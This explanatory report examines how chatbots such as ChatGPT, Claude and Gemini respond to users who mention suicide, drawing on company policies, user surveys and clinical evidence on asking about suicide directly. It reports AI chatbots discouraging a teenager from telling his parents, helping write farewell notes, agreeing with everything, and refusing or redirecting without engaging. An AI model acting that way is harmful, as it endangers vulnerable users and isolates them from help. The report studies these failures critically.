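# How chatbots should respond to suicidal users when lay expectations and clinical evidence differ

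## What chatbots do when a user mentions suicide

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for work, study and search, but also tell them about breakups, debts and bad nights, and some say they want to die. The chatbot then replies within seconds, usually with no human watching. It may ask a question, give the number of a crisis line, refuse to discuss the subject or invite the user to keep talking. The software may also alert someone else.

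No common standard settles how a chatbot should respond when a user mentions suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes companies developing their responses largely in isolation because legal worries and competition discourage them from sharing information. Public pressure grew after several deaths. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two: a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after months of exchanges with a chatbot that never urged him to talk to his family or a professional, and a 16-year-old who died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents. Few people would defend those replies, though nobody can know what either boy would have done without the chatbot.

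### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figure, an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

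Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes the 0.15% as more than a million users who "express suicidal thoughts", which is broader than what OpenAI counted. Someone who writes that they wish they would not wake up tomorrow may well fall outside the 0.15%, and someone who has that wish but doesn't mention it certainly does. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent, which is a broader category. Both estimates depend on OpenAI's detection methods, and the company warns that they may change materially as those methods change. Multiplying the weekly number of users by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may be counted in many weeks.

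Far more people bring chatbots ordinary distress. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, 20% of US adults under 30 ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study, reported in November, with much higher figures of nearly a third of adults and almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The results are more consistent than they seem, because Pew asked all adults and the November study counted only people who already use generative AI. The figure for people in severe distress matters most here because severe distress and suicidal ideation, though different, often occur together. It suggests that the users in the worst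 state are also the most likely to raise it with a chatbot.

### Levels of suicidal ideation, and the limits of prediction

"Mentions suicide" covers a lot of ground. Clinicians often sort it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a short series of questions that gives different professions a common vocabulary for severity. The part on ideation has five levels:

1. The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
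2. The person thinks of killing themselves, without having considered how.
3. The person has considered how, but does not intend to act.
4. The person has some intention of acting, without a worked-out plan.
5. The person has a plan, at least in part, and intends to carry it out.

The first level is passive suicidal ideation. The other four are active, and at the last two the person also intends to act. A separate part of the scale covers behaviour: attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations. OpenAI's 0.15% figure counts signs of planning or intent, so it corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5. The list excludes non-suicidal self-injury, where people hurt themselves without wanting to die, but many people are suicidal and also self-injure, and the companies' filters tend to group the two together.

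A risk level applies only to the moment when someone asked the user about it. People can move toward a crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, so an answer from the start of a long chat may be out of date by the end.

The scale describes a person's present state. Using it to forecast suicide is unreliable, even for clinicians. Saltz and Leibowicz quote a rule of thumb from Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A clinician who predicted death for all hundred would be wrong about at least ninety-six of them, while one who predicted it for none would miss every death. Past behaviour, especially an earlier attempt, is the strongest known predictor, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about it. A person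 labelled "low risk" may also soon act on thoughts they never voiced. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a later summary of the same project, rates the predictive power of any assessment as low.

Even suicidal ideation that a user has put into words is hard to detect without many false alarms, because so few messages contain it. If OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages is right, a million messages contain 500 that a detector should flag. A detector that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag 495 messages correctly and 9,995 by mistake, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. Real systems can do better by reading whole conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that it still has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

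So the harm a false alarm would do should weigh heavily in the choice of response. A novelist who is shown a helpline banner by mistake can dismiss it with one click. A police visit to someone who had no intention of acting is far more harmful, and may lead that person never to mention suicide again.

### The responses open to a chatbot

A company that cannot tell who will attempt suicide needs replies that are bearable for the many who will not and useful to the few who might. It can combine several of these:

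- The chatbot asks about suicide directly, for instance whether the person is thinking of it now and whether they have a plan.
- It acknowledges what the person said and invites them to say more.
- It makes a referral, meaning a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. This can stand in the reply itself or in a banner that separate software puts on the screen.
- It offers a way of coping. Grounding exercises are a common choice: the person names five things they can see, four they can touch and so on, to bring their attention back to the present.
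- It helps with safety planning, in which the person writes down their warning signs, ways of coping, contacts and steps to put dangerous means out of reach.
- It refuses, wholly or in part. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and still talk to the person who asked for it.
- It stops the conversation, or points to a crisis line and says nothing more.
- The company escalates the case, which means passing it to a human reviewer, a chosen contact, a parent or the emergency services.

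### What the companies had chosen by early 2026

Saltz and Leibowicz compared six companies as of February 2026, relying mainly on the companies' public documents. They state that the comparison is not a ranking. They wrote it as the primer for a March workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, which brought together AI companies, clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal.

| Company and product | Practice as of February 2026 |
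|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier, a small model that scans the conversation, triggers a crisis banner |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirection to crisis resources, without further conversation, when a message very probably concerns suicide or self-harm |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises and crisis line numbers |
| Meta (Llama) | Filters and banners that outside developers can switch on or leave off |
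| xAI (Grok) | Crisis resources, reportedly offered inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No public policy on suicidal users |

Nearly all the chatbots gave a crisis line, but they differed in what else they offered. Among the replies that Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce, one consists of an apology, a statement that the request contains material related to self-harm, and a web address. Another lists several helplines and suggests calling a friend, a therapist or a spiritual leader. Both replies were to people asking for dangerous information, which calls for more caution than a plain disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but they still differ strikingly in manner.

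Written policy also doesn't reliably predict what users see. Google's policy was to redirect users without continuing the conversation, but when Saltz and Leibowicz asked Gemini about self-injury that same month, it gave a long reply that included coping techniques such as cold water and hard exercise. The same model can behave differently in different products. Anthropic's protocol for suicide risk places automated detection in the company's own consumer app, so someone using Claude through another firm's app may never see the banner.

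In December 2025 Anthropic explained that, besides showing the banner, it trains Claude to respond with compassion and to point people toward helplines, professionals, friends or family. By the company's own standard, its newest models at the time replied appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk. They did worse in longer conversations, where Claude Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately in 86% of test scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. OpenAI has also reported that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

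### Changes since then

Google acted first, in April 2026, when *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a one-touch panel in Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line. Once the panel appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. That wording implies that the conversation can continue, so the February description of Gemini as redirecting users and then no longer replying no longer seems to hold.

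According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a user who dismisses the helpline banner will not see it again for about two hours. If the user gets worse in that time, any new referral has to come from Claude's reply. The banner now also links to a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes to fill in, and Koko receives nothing from the conversation with Claude. The plan gives people who will not phone a stranger a new option, since the banner previously offered only other people to talk to.

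OpenAI made two changes in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to notify, after human review, if the user seems to be in serious danger. In February, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicide cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the second change, which lets ChatGPT use warning signs from earlier conversations, which it could not do before. It draws on safety summaries, short factual notes that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says that on internal tests it built to be difficult, its safe-response score across separate conversations rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

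Outside testers also see progress, but with gaps. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on an August evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing even when the user's distress was apparent. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) covers research from October in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer the user anywhere.

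Those two findings seem to conflict on whether chatbots notice distress. The most likely explanation is that the settings differed. A chatbot may recognise despair when despair is the topic but miss it when the user has asked for a piece of writing. Neither finding shows what happens to real people afterwards. Zuromski and colleagues reviewed the research on young users and found no study that followed them over time to see whether talking to a chatbot changed their risk or their willingness to seek help.

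### The public, people with lived experience, and clinicians

Without outcome data, a judgement about the right response depends heavily on who is asked. The general public is the largest group and the one that opinion polls reach. People with lived experience have had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or attempted suicide. Clinicians treat such people and have legal duties toward them that no chatbot has. These groups overlap, since some clinicians have been suicidal, as have some respondents in any large public poll, usually without being identified.

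In a June survey of 3,488 adults, more Americans said that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than said that they help, but opinion differed by age and race (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, since adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those over 65 to have tried a chatbot for emotional support.

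People with lived experience disagree partly because different things have happened to them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some avoid helplines because they fear the police or involuntary hospitalization, and that others don't know helplines exist. Zuromski and colleagues cite qualitative research with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. These findings deserve attention, but a sample of chatbot users will tend to leave out people who would rather phone someone. Someone who has lived with passive ideation for years may also want something different from someone who survived an attempt last month.

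Clinicians disagree with one another too. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had picked an answer at random. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe a debate within the profession over whether to sort people by risk at all, since the labels are often wrong and a "high risk" label can harm someone who is no longer in acute distress.

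## What users and the public say they want

People who have used chatbots for emotional support give the highest rank to a reply that acknowledges a suicidal user and then shows crisis resources. This finding comes from a single survey, small but unusually specific, in which 202 US adults ranked six possible replies (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*). Opinion polls of the general public are far larger but address this question much less directly.

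The 202 participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. In the past year, all of them had used a chatbot for emotional support and had some mental health problem, ranging from symptoms of a diagnosed condition to self-harm or a psychiatric admission. Just over half (51.5%) had experienced suicidal ideation, and 37.1% had actively thought of killing themselves. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The researchers took most of their questions from Reddit, after analysing 230 posts there, many by people who had turned to AI in distress.

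### Ranking six replies

Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They then ranked the six replies from most to least appropriate. The last column of the table shows an invented respondent's answers, which help explain the researchers' score. The researchers don't state each reply's type, but the wording of the replies leaves little doubt.

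| Reply | Type | Invented respondent's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the user, then show standard crisis resources | Resource or handoff | 1 |
| Ask a few safety and context questions, then tailor the resources or next steps | Engagement | 2 |
| Show standard crisis resources at once, before anything else | Resource or handoff | 3 |
| Ask what help the user wants and stay in the conversation while offering options | Engagement | 4 |
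| Connect the user to a human immediately | Resource or handoff | 5 |
| Keep talking, with resources only on request or once danger looks immediate | Engagement | 6 |

The real participants' top choice was also a reply that acknowledges the user and then offers resources, ahead of one that offers resources immediately. Both replies offer the same help, so people seem to have valued the chatbot responding to the person before giving a phone number.

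Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Random answers would have put about 17% in each place. The wording may explain some of this split because it did not specify who the human would be. Some participants may have pictured a crisis counsellor and others a police officer. None of the six replies was a refusal or involved alerting a friend or relative whom the user had chosen in advance.

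To compare people at different levels of risk, Varadarajan and colleagues gave each participant a preference score, equal to the mean rank of the three engagement replies minus the mean rank of the three resource-or-handoff replies. The invented respondent ranked the engagement replies 2, 4 and 6, a mean of 4, and the others 1, 3 and 5, a mean of 3, which gives a score of +1. Because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means the person favours resources or a handoff. Scores can run from −3 to +3, and swapping two neighbouring replies of different types changes the score by two-thirds of a point.

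Participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year averaged +1.30, those with ideation +0.54, and those with two or more risk markers +0.07. The differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first and last groups differ noticeably, by a little less than two such swaps, but the last group's average was still slightly positive.

The average of +0.07 means that the group as a whole leaned neither way. A group opposed to referral would have had a clearly negative average, and none of these groups did. No individual can score exactly zero, because the six ranks add up to 21, an odd number, so the group must include people who lean in each direction. The average doesn't show how strongly they lean.

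The researchers conclude that support for escalation is weakest among the people for whom clinical guidelines would most recommend it. This slightly overstates the finding, because their score combines showing someone a helpline number, which leaves the next step to them, with an immediate handoff, which takes that step for them. People at higher risk may dislike the handoff but have no objection to the number. A company that removed its crisis line because of this score would be dropping part of the reply that the sample as a whole liked best.

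The group that averaged +1.30 also doesn't represent the general public, because its members, like the other participants, had mental health problems and had confided in a chatbot. All participants judged what is appropriate when "someone" discloses suicidal thoughts. They might want something different if they were suicidal themselves.

### Why people tell a chatbot

The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person. In the Varadarajan survey, 62.4% gave this reason, and it was also most often the single most important one, though for only 17.8%. Fear of judgement or misunderstanding came second, at 53.0%. Far fewer said that professional help cost too much (30.7%) or would come too late (29.2%). The survey listed four reasons to do with other people and only two to do with access, which raises the combined total for the first group but doesn't explain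 why burden was the most common single reason.

Only 40.1% of these people said they had nobody they trusted, so many must have had a confidant they didn't want to burden. About a fifth (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could have looked after him if the participant had been hospitalized.

That fear may partly explain the split over immediate handoff. People who turn to a chatbot to avoid involving anyone else may not want it to bring in another person right away. For the participant with the sick husband, talking to a counsellor would not have settled who would look after him.

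In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written testimony from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts (six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities). Among the respondents, 33% turned to a chatbot because they feared judgement, 32% because they had no professional or friend within reach at that moment, and 26% because they did not want to be a burden.

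The last figure is less than half of what the later survey found, and the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Respondents in the testimonial study wrote freely, and the researchers counted what they mentioned. The later participants ticked items on a list, and people tick many things they wouldn't have thought to mention. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common the worry is among suicidal people in general, but it is clearly common enough that chatbot designers should account for it.

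The testimonial study defined crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. The most common trigger was a conflict or loss involving another person (40%), and only four of the 53 people said they had turned to the chatbot while experiencing active suicidal ideation. The study is therefore weak evidence of what suicidal users want, but much better evidence of why people in acute distress turn to a chatbot.

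British evidence is similar. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the UK helpline charity Samaritans, reports what the charity's lived experience panel said in August 2025. Panel members described chatbots as always available, private and less judgmental than people, and some called them "better than nothing" outside office hours. They also worried that a chatbot might miss a crisis or misjudge its urgency. The briefing doesn't say how large the panel was or how the charity questioned it, so we can't tell how common these views are.

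Even so, when surveyed about suicidal thoughts, people preferred professional help to AI. In October 2025, for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 and asked a randomly chosen half to imagine having suicidal thoughts. These respondents rated seeking help from a professional and from AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful, each on a seven-point scale. They rated professionals two points higher. People who had thought of suicide in the past year viewed AI about the same way as those who had not. The heaviest users of AI rated it as highly as a professional for ordinary mental health concerns, but even they preferred the professional for suicidal thoughts.

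In a small study, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) found that their 58 participants, all with significant depression or anxiety, were less inclined to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to friends, family or professionals.

People's behavior doesn't always match their stated preference for therapists. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, people with suicidal ideation had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health. Someone can prefer a therapist and still use a chatbot when the therapist is unavailable, such as at night. They also may not want the chatbot to connect them to a stranger, because a therapist is someone they chose.

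### What they want the conversation to be like

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked how important seven qualities are when a chatbot gives emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5, followed by openness about the limits of privacy (4.34), practical guidance (4.31), respectful pushback (4.21), noticing a crisis (4.16) and asking what kind of help the person wants (4.07). Emotional warmth ranked last, at 3.99.

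Warmth ranked last but still scored high, at 3.99. Nearly everyone in the sample had already received warmth from a chatbot, and people may put more weight on what they don't reliably get. The question was also about emotional support in general, so the ranking doesn't show that someone who has just disclosed a wish to die wants a frank account of the model's limitations before a kind word, especially as the favourite among the six replies begins with acknowledgement.

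Participants' judgements of chatbot behaviours they had experienced are more telling. For each behaviour, they said whether a chatbot should act that way. The percentages in the table are rounded and cover only people who had experienced the behaviour.

| What the chatbot did | Should | It depends | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise the person's thoughts | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| Was warm and appropriately validating | 82 | 15 | 4 |
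| Suggested professional or crisis support | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Suggested a friend, relative, peer or community support | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| Offered another perspective or a reality check | 72 | 27 | 1 |
| Promised confidentiality | 70 | 17 | 13 |
| Acted like a human therapist | 34 | 47 | 19 |
| Encouraged the person to go on talking with it | 33 | 53 | 14 |
| Gave generic or repetitive responses | 8 | 28 | 64 |
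| Agreed with everything | 7 | 25 | 69 |

People disliked a chatbot that agreed with everything even more than a repetitive one. Such agreement would be dangerous if a suicidal user wrote that everyone would be better off without them, and this sample would not have wanted it. Participants who had encountered more of this automatic agreement also reported more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more alone, although a correlation can't show which came first.

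Helping people organise their thoughts had the broadest approval of any chatbot behaviour, though it gets much less attention in public debate than helplines do. Among the 98 participants who answered a question about holding back from suicidal or self-harm urges, it was also the behaviour most strongly associated with having held back.

In the confidentiality row, seven in ten of those who had been promised confidentiality thought a chatbot should promise it too. But a company that may pass a conversation to a human reviewer cannot honestly do so, and the sample rated honesty and openness about privacy above all other qualities. Honesty should take priority, because a person who later learns that the promise was false has every reason never to disclose anything again.

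Respondents were most likely to answer "it depends" when asked about chatbots inviting users to keep talking, and more than half gave that answer. Such invitations correlated with reliance on the chatbot, as did therapist-like conduct and promises of confidentiality. These correlations are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the behaviors cause reliance, because people who already rely heavily on a chatbot may have more conversations in which it says such things.

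### Approval of referral, and what people do next

The text of the Varadarajan paper reports that 97.9% of participants who had received a professional or crisis referral endorsed it, and that this was the behaviour participants endorsed most strongly. The paper's appendix, the source of the table above, doesn't support this. It shows that 80.3% said a chatbot should make such referrals, 18.0% said it depends and 1.7% said it should not. The 97.9% figure is close to the share who did not object. The 80.3% figure is safer to quote and is still a large majority.

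Despite this approval, there was no detectable link between how often participants' chatbots suggested professional or crisis support and whether participants reported contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 means no association. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the odds to a near doubling, so they don't show that referral is ineffective.

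The survey could have missed a real effect for several reasons. Most participants were already in care and had less need to contact a professional. Nine in ten had at some point received a suggestion to seek professional help, which leaves few people to compare them with. Chatbots may also recommend professionals most insistently to users who have already decided against seeing one. Randomised trials of referral uptake are a better test than surveys of this kind.

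Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer looked more promising. They were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49), but this may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to a user who has mentioned one.

In the testimonial study, nobody reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One respondent grew frustrated at constantly being told to call and eventually went to sleep. Zuromski and colleagues cite the same result, very probably from this study, so the two should be counted as one finding. The respondents were also disinclined to use helplines to begin with. More than half had never tried one, and only three said they would often or always be likely to.

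Ajmani and colleagues count 60% of their respondents as taking a "positive action" after talking to a chatbot. This includes 22% who used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested and 38% who turned to another person. Of all respondents, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. How many would have done so without the chatbot is unknown.

The experts in that study thought human contact essential, and one who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder argued that it is worthwhile partly because it is difficult. The respondents, however, often valued the chatbot because it was not a person. The researchers try to reconcile these views with a model of behaviour change in which people first contemplate a step, then prepare for it, then take it. In their view, someone who writes to a chatbot in a crisis is already contemplating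 help, often while also contemplating suicide, as one clinician observed. If the chatbot gives only a helpline number, that person has to act without preparing. They think the chatbot should help the person prepare by working out whom they could contact and what they might say, or by practising the conversation. One advocate suggested asking whether they have a place or a person to go to tomorrow.

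The proposal is sensible and consistent with the association with contacting trusted people, but it assumes that the user has somebody safe to contact. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and their problems were with him. Another was upset about being LGBTQ+ in a family and social circle that didn't know. Ajmani and colleagues also accept that a gradual approach may be wrong when the danger is immediate.

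### Polls of the general public

The representative polls tend to measure attitudes to the technology, so they are of little help to a designer deciding what a chatbot should say. In the June survey of US adults reported by Yam, 36% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for support with depression, 17% said that they do more to help, and 33% were not sure. The corresponding figures were 39%, 19% and 27% for loneliness, and 29%, 22% and 31% for stress. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support the most, were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%). Older adults were less negative mainly because so many had no opinion. These questions did not mention suicide.

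The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025) reports that in a representative poll of 2,046 US adults, 12% said they were likely to use a chatbot for mental health treatment or therapy in the next six months. This measures demand but not what those people would want in a crisis.

Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* reports that nearly six in ten of 1,568 New Jersey adults wanted rules on how chatbots deal with users who seek mental health advice. The sample came from a randomly recruited panel, which makes it better evidence than most online surveys. Support rose to nearly three-quarters among people who had used AI on mental health topics, so unfamiliarity can't explain the wish for oversight. But some people may favour regulation because they think chatbots talk too freely about suicide, and others because they think chatbots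 give a hotline number and then stop engaging. The researchers say that views on particular kinds of rules need more study.

Two commercial surveys asked questions closer to how a chatbot should reply. DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises lawyers on litigation strategy, surveyed 1,010 US residents eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. More than three-quarters supported safeguards such as blocking discussion of methods, providing hotline information or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers. DOAR's press release gives one figure for all three, though someone might well welcome a hotline number and object to a stranger reading their messages. DOAR used the questions to show lawyers how jurors may see a death after the fact, when almost any safeguard looks reasonable.

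*AI Mental Health Crisis Detection* reports on a survey of 1,000 Americans by Iris Telehealth, a company that sells remote psychiatric care to hospitals. The company's notice *New Survey* dates the survey to August 2025. If AI detected that someone might be at risk of self-harm, 32% wanted to be told and left in full control of seeking help, 28% wanted the AI to contact a relative or friend chosen beforehand, and 27% wanted a call from a trained counsellor within half an hour. 22% trusted the AI to connect them to a professional without explicit permission.

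These shares add up to 109%, so people could evidently choose more than one option, and adding up the last three would not show a majority for escalation. No option had a majority, and the 202 chatbot users were similarly split over immediate handoff. Among baby boomers, 74% preferred to call for help themselves, compared with 20% of Generation Z.

The scenario also differed considerably from a conversation with ChatGPT. Iris Telehealth described software that might monitor a patient's face, voice and typing, with clinicians ready to step in. Its headline result was that 73% want human providers to have the final say in an emergency. The company supplies such providers, so it has a commercial interest in that result. The finding may still be true, but designers should look for independent confirmation before relying on it.

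Respondents in most of these polls are thinking about other people or about a product they may never use, and it is easy to favour strong intervention for a stranger. The higher score among participants without suicidal ideation fits the idea that people want more intervention the less they are at risk themselves. But no study has yet shown the same set of replies to both the general public and people with lived experience, so whether this holds for the public remains a guess.

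### Satisfied users and safe ones

Most people who have used chatbots for support say it helped. In the Varadarajan survey, 74.8% often or very often found their conversations helpful or relieving, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. In the testimonial study, 79.2% were satisfied. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 91.7% of young Americans who had used chatbots for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. Of these users, 63.3% had told no one they were doing this, so in most cases nobody else could have noticed bad advice.

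In the Varadarajan survey, 54.0% of participants reported that a chatbot had done at least one thing the researchers class as facilitating harm: encouraging or normalising harmful behaviour, discouraging the person from talking to others, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal ideation and 66.7% among those with it. Of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 reported such behaviour. People with and without suicidal ideation described the same benefits, but those with ideation reported more harm and more reliance on chatbots. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots responded worse to people with ideation or whether those people brought up more difficult things.

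Participants were also less satisfied with AI's help in staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. This was a very or extremely important goal for 107 participants, 65 of whom said that AI helped with it often or almost every time.

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* found both good and bad experiences among chatbot users. The charity polled 2,000 people, according to The Independent, and 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 21% said they had received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The 9% figure relies on users' own judgment of the cause, and some of them might have had such thoughts anyway. Still, a company that measured only the share of satisfied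 customers would miss these reports.

All such surveys also exclude people who died after talking to a chatbot, and people still in crisis are unlikely to spend 45 minutes on a questionnaire. This makes user reports poor evidence of which replies keep people alive, though they are good evidence of what makes people feel dismissed, what they will put up with and why they avoid other help.

### What no representative poll has asked

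No representative poll appears to have put a suicidal disclosure in front of the general public and had people choose between replies. Several more specific questions are open too:

- Should a chatbot go on talking to someone who has declined a referral, and how often should it recommend outside help again?
- Should it answer questions about suicide that have nothing to do with methods?
- Whom may a company contact without the user's consent, and how serious must the danger be?
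- Would people choose the same reply for themselves as for a stranger or for their own child?

A good poll would also ask respondents whether they have been suicidal, and report separately the answers of those who have. Otherwise, readers will mistake the views of a majority who have mostly never been suicidal for the views of everyone.

Microsoft Research's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI* describes a larger planned study of lived experience, a survey of about 400 US adults on how chatbots could support people in a suicidal crisis. The sample will not be representative, because participants must have used a chatbot for mental health support or know someone who has. Lived experience in this survey also includes having been close to someone who was suicidal or self-harmed. A suicidal child and their parent may want opposite things from a chatbot, so the results will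 be far more useful if the researchers analyze the two kinds of experience separately.

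## What clinical research supports, and how far it applies to chatbots

Clinical research firmly supports asking people directly about suicide. Support is fair for safety planning combined with follow-up calls, and weaker for most other things a chatbot might do. In nearly all of this research, the help came from a person, so a designer has to judge both how good the evidence for a practice is and whether the practice would still work if a chatbot delivered it.

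Suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so few trials are large enough to show that a practice prevents deaths. If 1% of a group of patients would die by suicide within a year and a treatment prevented a quarter of those deaths, a trial would need about 22,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore usually count suicide attempts, which are much more common, or measure whether people feel better or whether helpers know more. Training can improve helpers' test scores without preventing any deaths.

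### Asking directly

Many doctors have worried that asking about suicide could give patients the idea. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 23% of 170 German primary-care physicians would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for this reason. A third of 103 English general practitioners surveyed believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

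The evidence doesn't support the fear that asking people about suicide harms them. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, and none found a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation among people who were asked about it. In the largest of the controlled comparisons, 1,172 high-school students filled in a questionnaire with questions about suicide and 1,170 filled in one without them. Two days later, the first group was no more distressed than the second. DeCou and Schumann (2017), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 articles that specifically examined whether asking causes harm and found no significant effect. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a later meta-analysis that also found no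 harm, and often some benefit, especially in adolescents.

These are averages, and some people feel worse. In one study that Dazzi and colleagues describe, researchers spent two years repeatedly assessing 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Suicidality rose during 16.4% of the sessions and fell during 17.5%, so the average hardly moved, but 77% of the women had at least one session in which it rose. In another study, 22% of 63 people with a history of self-harm or suicidality felt worse after an interview about it, and 57% felt better. Most of those who felt worse said the interview had reminded them of their difficulties.

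*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to the review, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will decide to die after being asked about suicide. That is true, but it is also true of people who are not asked. The letter concerns research, where leaving out the question loses some data. When a user has already hinted at suicide, leaving it out may mean that nobody finds out whether they are considering it.

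Dazzi and colleagues go further and suggest that talking about suicide may reduce ideation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In one study they cite, 54 adolescents who had been psychiatric inpatients completed five assessments over two years, and those who were most suicidal at the start improved most. However, people who enter a study at their worst tend to improve regardless of what they are asked. It is therefore safer to regard asking about suicide as a harmless way to learn something important than as a treatment.

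The main reason to ask about suicidal thoughts is that people often don't volunteer them, and a model can't detect what a user hasn't written. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested software that uses people's written answers to judge how much support they need. The software did significantly better when one of the questions was explicitly about suicidality. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the psychotherapists who supplied the reference judgments had just assessed suicidality themselves.

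How to phrase the question is less settled. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016), in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, found considerable evidence on what clinicians should assess but little on how they should ask or respond. In *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory* (Coohey, Neblett and Knox, 2021), five specialists rated possible counsellor replies on a six-point scale and differed considerably (a standard deviation of 1.45) on whether it is appropriate to ask "Have you thought about hurting yourself?" The more direct question, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", is less ambiguous. Someone who self-injures without wanting to die could truthfully answer yes to the indirect question, and someone who wants to die but doesn't think of it as hurting themselves could answer no.

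### Practices with evidence on suicidal behaviour

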